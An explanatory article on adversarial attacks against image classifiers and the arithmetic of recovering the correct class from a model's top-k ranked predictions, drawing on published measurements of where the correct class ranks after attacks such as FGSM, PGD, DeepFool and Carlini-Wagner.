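# Recovering correct answers from a model's top-k predictions under adversarial attack

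## Ranked predictions, adversarial attacks and the arithmetic of recovery

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which score every class and answer with the one that scores highest. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes a wrong class score highest, often without any difference a person would notice. The correct class may still rank second or third, in which case a further step that re-examines the few leading classes could in principle recover it. How often this step succeeds depends on how far the correct class fell and on whether the attacker knew about the step.

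### From scores to a ranked list

The raw score of a class is its logit. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A larger logit always gives a larger $p_i$, so sorting the classes by either one gives the same ranking. The first $k$ classes in that ranking are the candidate list, or top-k.

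The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. In an invented example, a model gives a photograph of a cat logits of 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox". The margin is 0.8, and softmax gives about 68%, 31% and 1%. An attack that moves the logits to 4.4, 4.6 and 1.1 makes the margin −0.2. The model's answer is now "dog", with "cat" second at 44%. A negative margin measures how far the correct class is behind the top class, but it doesn't give the correct class's rank, because in a problem with many classes a dozen others could have logits between those two.

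Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs whose correct class ranks first. Top-k accuracy is the share whose correct class appears anywhere in the candidate list, and it is also called coverage when a second step works from that list. The two can differ considerably even without an attack, which is why image-recognition results often include a top-5 figure. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the Inception v3 network, which has 96% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* that web search, recommender systems and commercial image-labelling services return the list itself to users.

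Coverage never falls as $k$ grows, but some of the increase is due to chance. A random ranking of ten classes places the correct one in the top five half the time.

### How attacks change the first choice

An attack replaces an input $x$ with a nearby input $x'$. "Nearby" usually means that some distance between $x$ and $x'$ is no more than a limit $\epsilon$. Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the $L_0$ distance is the number of altered pixels. For example, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one of their tests with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled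 from 0 to 1, this limit lets each value change by about eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that such limits are a poor match for what real attackers can do. They argue that the limits are still useful because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser conditions too.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class the attacker chose.

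Most attacks follow gradients: they compute how each pixel affects some measure of the model's error (the loss) and move the pixels accordingly. The standard loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes one step and moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

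$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the inputs this produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. High confidence in a wrong class leaves little probability for the other classes but does not determine their order, so the correct class can still rank second with a probability of 1%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation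 Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

FGSM and PGD spend a fixed allowance. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) look instead for the smallest change that works. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, works out which is nearest, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. (It adds a 2% overshoot so as to end up across the boundary rather than on it.) CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, and for a target class $t$ the penalty is

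$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This penalty measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting Carlini and Wagner used in their main attacks, the penalty stops falling once the two logits are equal. With a larger $\kappa$, it keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner tried seven such penalties, and cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly used, performed worst.

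Results depend heavily on how carefully the attack is tuned, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to adjust: two improved versions of PGD, a minimal-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy (accuracy on inputs perturbed by the strongest attack tried within the limit) was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

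Each of these is normally a top-1 attack. It succeeds once the model's top prediction is wrong, regardless of where the correct class then ranks.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs rather than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

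where PGD finds a damaging perturbation $\delta$ for each training example and ordinary training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. That figure is of historical interest only, but it illustrates the situation in which rescoring is most interesting: a model that is right about half the time under attack, and whose other answers might be near misses.

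### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sorts attackers into four levels of knowledge, from white-box (complete access to the model and its defences) through grey-box and black-box to no-box. White-box evaluation is the most common because it permits the strongest attacks.

The label "white-box" can mislead when a system has two stages, with a base model that produces a list of candidate answers and a selector that rescores them and picks the final one. An attacker might know every parameter of the base model without knowing that the selector exists. PGD on the base model is then a white-box attack on that model but a blind attack on the whole system. Many experiments on rescoring use this kind of attack, so their results hold only for an attacker who ignores the selector.

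The demanding test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Here that means knowledge of the selector. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and regard such results as being of very limited utility. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues support this view in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests devised by their own designers.

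### Two different top-k accuracies

"Top-k accuracy under attack" can mean how often the correct class remains in the top k predictions after either a top-1 attack or a top-k attack, which tries to push the correct class out of the list or control what the list contains. Both measurements are valid, but they can differ greatly.

In *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) compared two attacks on a ResNet-20 network using CIFAR-10 images. DeepFool removed the original class from first place on every image but never from the top five. Their own method, kFool, extends DeepFool to target several class boundaries at once. When aimed at the top five, it removed the original class from the list on 99.6% of images. Coverage at $k=5$ was therefore 100% when the attack targeted only first place and 0.4% when it targeted the whole top five. The attacker's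 choice of $k$ also matters, since kFool removed the class from the top five on only 5% of images when aimed at the top three.

These results are for the class that the model originally predicted, which is not always the correct one. kFool's perturbations were also larger than DeepFool's, more than twice the size in the version aimed at the top three, so the two attacks were not compared at equal strength.

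Some top-1 attacks alter images much more than DeepFool does. FGSM's perturbations were about 29 times as large as DeepFool's by the $L_2$ measure, and they pushed the original class out of the top five on 44% of the images, compared with 50% for a random ordering.

Coverage under a particular attack is an upper bound on coverage under the strongest attack within the same perturbation limit, because a stronger attack may exist. A lower bound needs a proof. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the limit can cause an error. Jia and colleagues extended this idea from the model's first choice to its top-k list.

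### When rescoring helps

The selector can only return something that is in the list. So if $C_k$ is coverage and $S$ is the selector's accuracy on the covered inputs,

$$\text{final accuracy} = C_k \times S$$

Without a selector the model would have scored its top-1 accuracy, $A_1$. Rescoring therefore helps only if

$$S > \frac{A_1}{C_k}$$

If a hypothetical model has 47% top-1 accuracy and 72% top-2 accuracy under attack, the selector must be right on more than 47/72, or about 65%, of covered inputs to improve on the model's top-1 accuracy.

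| Selector's accuracy on covered inputs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss between the two candidates) | 36.0% |
| 60% | 43.2% |
| 65.3% | 47.0% |
| 80% | 57.6% |
| 100% | 72.0% |

Always taking the model's first candidate is right on 47 of every 72 covered inputs, or about 65%. A selector has to beat that rate to improve the system, so one that is right 60% of the time makes it worse.

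Out of 1,000 inputs, the correct class is ranked first on 470, second on 250 and absent from the list on 280. A selector raises accuracy by rescuing some of the 250, but lowers it by overturning some of the 470 that were already right. If it wrongly overturns a tenth of the 470, it loses 47 and must rescue at least 48 of the 250 to improve overall accuracy. With the same 47 losses, rescuing half of the 250 gives a final accuracy of 54.8%.

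A selector must be more accurate to break even on clean inputs than on attacked ones, and it has to run on both because the system generally doesn't know which inputs have been attacked. If the same model has 94% top-1 and 98% top-2 accuracy on clean inputs (again invented figures), the break-even point is about 96%. An undefended model, by contrast, may have a top-1 accuracy near zero under attack, so almost any selector would improve it. A large gain from zero is therefore weak evidence that the selector is good. For example, if an attack only swapped the top two classes, always picking the second would recover every correct answer, but the same rule would get most clean inputs wrong.

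A longer list lowers the break-even point but gives the selector more wrong candidates to avoid. If the top five in the running example included the correct answer for 90% of inputs, break-even would drop to about 52%, but the list would contain four wrong candidates instead of one.

The formula is an identity, but only for one fixed set of attacked inputs. It is tempting to take coverage from a paper that used PGD, take selector accuracy from an experiment that used something else, and multiply. The product describes no actual attacker. An adaptive attacker can also choose, input by input, whichever of two failures is cheaper to cause:

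- The correct answer is not in the list. No selector can repair this, however good it is; only a longer list or a more robust base model can.
- The correct answer is in the list and the selector picks another candidate. Here the base model has done its part, and the remedy is a better selector.

In the running example with an 80% selector, the correct answer is missing from the top k for 280 of every 1,000 inputs, and the selector picks wrongly on another 144. A top-k attack aims to reduce coverage. High coverage alone is not a defence, because an attack on the selector can ruin the accuracy of the final answers while leaving coverage at 72%.

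With two classes, the correct class is always ranked first or second, so top-2 coverage is 100% under every attack and carries no information. The break-even point equals top-1 accuracy, and the selector is a second classifier performing the same task as the first.

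## Measurements of where the correct class ranks after an attack

Most evaluations of an attack record only whether the model's first choice changed. A few researchers have also recorded where the correct class ranked after the attack. Their results range from the correct class ranking second nearly every time to it almost never appearing in the top five.

### An adversarially trained network under FGSM and PGD

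The figures that matter most for rescoring come from Yan's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*. Yan adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD (PGD-20), both with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Correct class is in the | PGD-20 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 46.62% | 55.11% |
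| Top 2 | 71.71% | 76.22% |
| Top 3 | 81.60% | 85.20% |

Under PGD-20, top-2 accuracy is 25 points higher than top-1. The break-even point for a selector is 65% with two candidates and 57% with three. Even a perfect two-candidate selector would stay about 13 points below the network's 84.56% accuracy on clean images.

Subtracting each row from the one below it shows where the correct class ranked when the network was wrong. Under PGD-20, it was second in 47% of the errors, third in 19% and lower in 34%. If its rank had been random among the nine places below first, it would have been second in 11%. PGD-20 caused more errors than FGSM, but the split under FGSM was almost the same (47%, 20% and 33%), so PGD-20 didn't push the correct class much further down.

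Yan concludes from the table that the true class very probably stays among the top two or three logits even when an attack succeeds, and uses this to justify a method that reweights the network's internal channels with feedback from the leading classes. That is fair for all test images taken together, since the true class is in the top three for 82% of them, but the share falls to about two in three among the misclassified images.

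Some of those errors have little to do with the attack, because the network already misclassified about 15% of the clean images. Top-1 accuracy under PGD-20 also varied widely by class, at 69.0% for automobiles and 16.7% for cats. The thesis included a stronger attack, PGD with 100 steps, which lowered top-1 accuracy to 44.72%, so the 71.71% is best treated as an upper bound on how often a two-candidate list would include the correct class.

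An experiment in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) points the same way, although it didn't measure rank. It used a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that gives up some accuracy on clean images for resistance to attack. PGD changed the prediction on 2,908 of the 8,492 test images that the network had classified correctly. A second PGD attack, this time against the wrong predictions, returned 1,928 of the 2,908 images (66%) to the correct class. Picking at random from the other nine classes would have been right about 11% of the time. An untargeted attack tends to end in whichever class is easiest to reach, and for most of these images that was the correct one. But the easiest class to reach doesn't always have the second-highest logit, so the 66% can't be used as a top-2 figure.

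### The fooling rate at rank K

The fooling rate of an attack is the share of images on which it changes the predicted label. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, extended it to lower ranks. Their fooling rate at rank $K$, or FR@K, counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the original label out of the top $K$:

$$\text{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{original label of image } i \notin \text{top-}K \text{ after the attack}\,\big]$$

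The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At $K=1$ the formula gives the ordinary fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly, so the original label is the correct class and coverage is $1 - \text{FR@}K$.

The experiments covered seven attacks on four standard networks, at $K$ = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, CW, I-FGSM-LL, UAP and GD-UAP. I-FGSM-LL takes repeated FGSM steps towards the class the model considers least likely. UAP and GD-UAP each produce a single perturbation that works on many images, and GD-UAP needs no training data. All the attacks except DeepFool and CW had an $L_\infty$ limit of 10, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

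DeepFool's curve drops to zero almost immediately. It did not push the correct class below third place on any of the 10,000 images, and on nearly all of them it only swapped the first two labels. This held for all four networks and agrees with the CIFAR-10 result of Tursynbek and colleagues. DeepFool stops just past the nearest class boundary, so the correct class usually ends up second. CW's curves look much like DeepFool's.

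PGD's curves stay high. To compare attacks with one number, Mopuri and colleagues took the area under each curve. The area is near 0 if the correct class stays at the top of the list, and near 1 if the attack nearly always pushes it far down.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
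| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (each) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FR@K can only fall as $K$ grows, so areas of 0.68 to 0.83 mean that PGD pushed the correct class out of the top five on most images. A selector choosing from five candidates could have recovered few correct answers.

The area, however, combines how often the attack succeeds with how far it demotes the correct class. An image on which the attack fails counts as zero at every $K$, so FGSM's 0.19 on ResNet-152 could reflect small demotions, frequent failures or both.

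CW's figure needs more caution because it depends on the attack's settings. In further tests on GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues raised CW's learning rate, which controls the size of each step the attack takes. The correct class fell further in the ranking, but the image also changed more, and the distortion was large at rates above 0.1. CW merely swaps two labels when it is tuned to change the image very little.

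### Whole rankings, and what the attacker asks for

Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks*, took two measures from research on search engines. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the ranking after an attack with the clean ranking. Each leading class on the clean image gets a relevance value based on its logit, the values count for less the lower the class appears in the attacked list, and a clean image scores 1. The other measure, defense reciprocal rank (DRR), follows only the correct class. If that class has rank $R$ and a score $P$ between 0 and 1,

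$$\text{DRR} = \frac{1 + P}{R + 1}$$

and DRR is zero if the class is outside the candidate list, which in their experiments had five places.

In one example, a photograph of a toy poodle, two attacks both count as errors under top-1 accuracy but leave the correct class at different ranks. The model gave the clean image a probability of 62% for "toy poodle" and 37% for "miniature poodle". FGSM reversed their order, with 57% for the miniature and 43% for the toy, for a DRR of 0.48. A targeted CW attack put "snowmobile" first with a probability of only 0.5% and left "toy poodle" in eleventh place, for a DRR of zero.

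The full experiment used VGG19 on ImageNet, with about 550 successfully attacked images for each of five attacks. The three untargeted attacks (FGSM, CW and the boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions) mostly reordered the first one or two predictions. The two targeted attacks, CW and an older optimisation method, L-BFGS, disturbed the whole list. CW is in both groups, so the attacker's goal affected the ranking even when the basic method stayed the same.

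Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, give direct numbers for the same contrast. They attacked networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Images | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.25% | 84.98% |
| DeepFool | 42.54% | 82.59% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.72% | 64.06% |
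| FGSM, random target | 0.10% | 9.30% |
| FGSM, least likely class as target | 0.01% | 0.70% |

After untargeted FGSM, the correct class remained in the top five predictions on 64% of images. When FGSM targeted the least likely class, the correct class was in the top five on 0.7% of images, below the 1.4% expected from a random ordering.

DeepFool's top-1 accuracy of 42.54% is surprisingly high for an attack that is supposed to change every prediction. This is partly because DeepFool moves the image away from the class the model predicted, which was wrong on 46% of the clean images, so the attack sometimes corrects a mistake by accident. Such corrections can't explain the whole figure, because for a third of those mistakes the correct class wasn't in the clean top five. DeepFool almost certainly left many predictions unchanged, so its top-5 figure partly reflects failed attacks. Among the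 images the model got wrong after the attack, the correct class ranked second to fifth in 70% of cases for DeepFool and 57% for untargeted FGSM.

### The wrong class was often already near the top

*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu, 2019) gives separate names to two ranks that are easy to confuse. The old label's new rank (OLNR) is where the original prediction ends up after the attack, and the new label's old rank (NLOR) is where the wrong class stood on the clean image. The paper reports each as a mean over the misclassified images, which can hide how widely the ranks vary. For example, an average OLNR of 50 could mean that the original label fell to about 50th place on every image, or that it fell to second on half of them and 98th on the other half.

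OLNR determines a selector's coverage if the original prediction was correct, but two of the larger studies in this area are mainly about NLOR.

Li and colleagues found that the wrong class produced by untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50 had been the second most likely class on the clean image in 41.10% of cases, and had ranked second to fifth in 73.87%. For DeepFool, the figures were 65.79% and 92.10%. A class picked at random from the other 364 would be the second-ranked one about 0.3% of the time. The pattern was weaker on AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, where the wrong class under untargeted FGSM had ranked second on the clean image in 29.90% of cases.

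In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues studied attacks that transfer, where an image built to fool one network also fools another. They started with 19,025 images that all seven networks classified correctly and collected 289,244 transferred examples. The CW attack produced 115,695 of these, and in 59.8% of them the wrong class had been in the top three for the unperturbed image. PGD produced the other 173,549, and the share was nearly the same, at 59.5%, even though its perturbation limit of 38/255 was almost five times the limit in Yan's experiment. Across both attacks, 71.1% of the wrong classes had been in the top five for the unperturbed image.

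Many of these mistakes were between similar classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, and about 85% of the examples made from photographs of canines were classified as a different canine.

None of this shows that the correct class ends up second. Suppose a network correctly ranks "toy poodle" first and ranks "miniature poodle" second. One attack raises "miniature poodle" to the top and also lifts twenty other breeds above "toy poodle". The wrong class was second before the attack, but the correct class is now twenty-second. Another attack lifts "snowmobile" from rank 900 to first and leaves the order of the other classes unchanged. Yet the correct class is now second, and a selector could still find it.

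On GoogLeNet, Mopuri and colleagues found that image-specific attacks, including PGD, often replaced one dog breed with another. Although PGD often chose a similar wrong class, it also pushed the correct class far down the ranking, with the largest area of any attack in their table. In the experiments of Brama and colleagues, the new top class had often ranked far down on the clean image, but the correct class was still in the top five.

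The wrong class can help identify the correct one even when the correct one is missing from the model's top-k predictions. Li and colleagues built a table of which original classes tend to lead to which wrong ones under a given attack, then used it to guess the correct class from the wrong label alone. Against FGSM with the least likely class as target, five guesses from the table included the correct class on 15.42% of images, compared with 0.70% for ResNet-50's own top five. Against untargeted FGSM, the table did worse than the network, at 32.82% compared with 64.06%. The method needs labelled examples of the same attack, and it is less accurate when the attack must produce a high-confidence error. On AlexNet, five guesses included the original prediction on 37.34% of images under ordinary untargeted FGSM, but on only 21.59% when the attack had to give the wrong class a probability above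 0.9.

The correct class is also harder for the selector to identify when the wrong class already ranked high on the clean image, because the two classes will often be similar, such as two types of poodle.

### What the rank depends on

The type of attack has the best-documented effect, because Li and colleagues ran four attacks on the same network and got top-5 accuracies from 82.59% down to 0.70%. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave the correct class near the top. Attacks that keep raising the loss, or that aim for a distant target, can push it much further down, even though none of them sets out to remove it from the list. (Top-k attacks do, and some use a loss designed to lower the correct class's rank.)

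There is less evidence on the effect of perturbation size. CW pushed the correct class further down the ranking when a higher learning rate produced larger changes, and FGSM, which alters images far more than DeepFool, also pushes it down further. But in both comparisons, something besides size also changed. Neither Yan nor Mopuri and colleagues measured rank while varying only $\epsilon$, which would be the obvious test.

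A top-3 list contains the correct class by chance for 30% of inputs when there are ten classes and 0.3% when there are a thousand, so chance accounts for some of the high coverage on CIFAR-10. With more classes, the correct one can also drop further in the ranking, particularly on ImageNet, where dozens of similar breeds could move ahead of it together. The 64% top-5 figure for untargeted FGSM on Places365 is therefore stronger evidence that the output still carries information about the correct class than the same figure would be on CIFAR-10.

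Adversarial training probably makes a large difference to where the correct class ranks after an attack. PGD left the correct class in the top three on 82% of images for Yan's adversarially trained network, but removed it from the top five on most images for the standard ImageNet networks. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the ImageNet networks also had a hundred times as many classes and faced a slightly larger limit. Yan's normally trained ResNet-18 had 0% top-1 accuracy under attack, and its top-2 accuracy would isolate the effect of training much better. Tests on adversarially trained ImageNet networks would show whether the correct class still ranks near the top with a thousand classes.

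Networks of that kind are now common, but there appear to be no published rank or top-5 figures for the correct class from 2025 or 2026. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with a benchmark of robust ImageNet models, gives only top-1 accuracy on 5,000 AutoAttack images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also gives only top-1 accuracy for its four adversarially trained ImageNet networks under AutoAttack and 100-step PGD. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) has a top-5 column for a robust ImageNet network, with 20.3% for its strongest attack, but that column seems to count how often the attacker's chosen class enters the top five. These evaluations all compute a score for every class already, so recording the correct class's rank would take little extra work.

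## Why the correct class often stays near the top

An untargeted top-1 attack succeeds as soon as one wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class. If the attack stops there, the correct class ranks second. A short proof shows this for any network whose logits change continuously with the input.

The smallest change to a correctly classified image that makes any wrong class tie with the correct one cannot put another wrong class ahead. Every wrong class starts behind the correct one, so a class that was ahead would have tied with it earlier on the straight line from the original image, at a smaller change. Pushing the image slightly further therefore puts one wrong class first and leaves the correct class second, unless two wrong classes tied with it at the same point.

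The same reasoning applies to any attack that moves the input gradually and stops at the first decision boundary it crosses. Real attacks only approximate this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. A single step of finite length can also cross two boundaries.

The proof doesn't cover FGSM and PGD because they don't stop at the decision boundary. The correct class's rank after either attack depends on which loss the attack increases.

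### How cross-entropy moves the logits

Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

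where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class (the "one-hot" label). Raising the loss lowers the correct class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to its own probability. Most of the upward push therefore goes to the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit.

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) use this gradient to compare losses, assuming for simplicity that an attacker can change the logits directly. If a network's logits are 4, 3 and 0 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the gradient is about −0.28, 0.27 and 0.01. Moving the logits by a step of size 2 along this gradient gives the second row below, and recomputing the gradient before each further step gives the remaining rows.

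| Steps taken | Correct class | Runner-up | Third class | Rank of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 4.56 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 6.34 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 4 | −1.41 | 8.33 | 0.08 | 3 |

The attack succeeds after one step, but the correct class stays second until the fourth step. It then drops to third because its logit has fallen so far; the logit of the class that overtakes it has hardly changed.

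With small steps, the wrong classes keep their order, since whichever has the higher logit also rises faster. The correct class falls below them one at a time, and its final rank depends on how many logits lie between where it started and where it ended. In this example, it has only two to pass. With a thousand classes, it may have hundreds, and many could be close together. Zhang and colleagues observed that a network's logits nearly always sum to almost zero, so if the correct class's logit has turned negative, it is below average.

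Cross-entropy also has no upper bound. When the wrong class is far ahead, $L$ roughly equals the gap between the two logits, so widening the gap by one unit adds about one unit of loss. An attack with allowance left will keep widening the gap.

### Why a high loss is not the same as an error

Cross-entropy measures how little probability the correct class has, and this is not the same as whether another class has more. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate the difference with two possible outputs of a network (they call them logits, but the numbers are probabilities). With ten classes and a small constant set to 0.01, the outputs are:

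- **A:** 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the other eight.
- **B:** 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for one wrong class and zero for the rest.

The network misclassifies only B, but the cross-entropy loss is higher at A (2.21) than at B (0.71). An attack that maximised this loss and could reach either point would therefore end at A and fail to cause an error.

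Robey and colleagues also give a full example using a linear classifier with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, where the first class is correct. At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0. Within an $L_2$ limit of 0.8, the change that maximises cross-entropy raises $x_2$ by 0.8, which gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0 and leaves the correct class first. A diagonal move of the same length gives 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier makes an error and ranks the correct class second, even though the loss is slightly lower (0.92 instead of 0.97).

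Their remedy is to target each wrong class separately, maximising the amount by which its logit exceeds the correct class's, and then keep the best result. They prove that this finds an error whenever one exists within the limit, provided the attacker finds the true maximum. Gradient methods aren't guaranteed to find it for a neural network. The practical difference was modest. On a ResNet-18 they had trained with PGD, accuracy was 45.91% after 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% after ten steps of their attack.

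Cross-entropy does limit how far the correct class can have fallen. If it ranks $r$-th, then $r$ classes, including itself, each have a probability of at least $p_y$. Probabilities sum to one, so

$$r \le \frac{1}{p_y} = e^{L}$$

A correct class with more than a third of the probability must be in the top two. But a high loss does not mean the correct class ranks low. At a loss of 6, it could be anywhere from first to 403rd on ImageNet.

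### What changes when the attacker moves pixels

An attacker can't set logits one by one. Changing a pixel changes all of them together, and Croce and Hein write the gradient that an attack actually follows as a weighted sum of every class's own pixel gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, \nabla_x z_i$$

A small step of size $\eta$ in this direction changes the logit of class $j$ by about

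$$\Delta z_j \approx \eta \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, \big(\nabla_x z_i \cdot \nabla_x z_j\big)$$

The dot product is large when the same pixel changes raise the scores of both classes. The worked example effectively sets it to 1 for a class with itself and 0 for any two different classes, as if no two classes shared visual features.

Suppose instead that the two wrong classes are similar, with a dot product of 0.8. Raising the runner-up's logit now raises the third class's logit too. After three steps of size 2, the logits are 0.55 for the correct class, 6.42 for the runner-up and 2.79 for the third class, so the correct class drops to third place one step sooner, and by a wide margin.

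Pixel changes that strengthen features shared by the runner-up and the correct class raise both logits without changing their order, so an attack has to target the features that distinguish the two. A toy poodle and a miniature poodle may have very few of these. Their logits are probably close already, and a small change can swap them before any unrelated class gets close. Similar classes can therefore keep the correct class in second place under a weak attack. If many of them differ from it in the same way, a strong attack can push it well down the list. This is conjecture. The dot products are easy to compute for a real network, but none of these experiments related them to the correct class's final rank.

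Ozbulak and colleagues found that errors also tend to stay among similar classes in groups much smaller than ImageNet's many dog breeds, so the dog breeds aren't the only cause. Only 13 ImageNet classes are felines, so a wrong class picked at random would be another feline about 1% of the time, but 51% of the transferred examples made from feline images ended up in feline classes. For the nine classes of spiders and their relatives, the figure was 52%.

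The logit-only example does not fully explain targeted attacks. Lowering the target's cross-entropy raises its logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the logits start at 4, 3 and 0, with the correct class first, two steps of size 2 toward the third class change them to 1.75, 1.73 and 3.52. The correct class is now second, and with small steps it would stay second indefinitely. Yet when Li and colleagues aimed FGSM at the least likely class, the correct class was almost never in the top five. The difference must come from shared features, FGSM's single large step, or both.

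The example also exaggerates how an attack speeds up. Its steps grow as the correct class loses probability, whereas FGSM and PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Their step size therefore doesn't depend on the gradient's size, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this rounding problem on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, where PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. When gradients round to zero, the correct class stays first only because of a numerical fault in the attack.

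### What adversarial training does to the logits

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinarily and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits on average and smaller gaps between the highest logit and the next. On CIFAR-10, the most common gap was near zero, and few gaps were above five.

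Whether a prediction survives an attack depends on how far the attack can move the logits compared with the gaps between them. Among the adversarially trained networks' predictions, those with large gaps were the most likely to survive. Small logits alone can't explain robustness, because dividing every logit by ten shrinks all the gaps but leaves every ranking unchanged.

Seguin and colleagues present a mathematical model in which images with large gaps have larger disturbances to their logits. The model supports the idea that networks with smaller gaps can also be steadier, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions.

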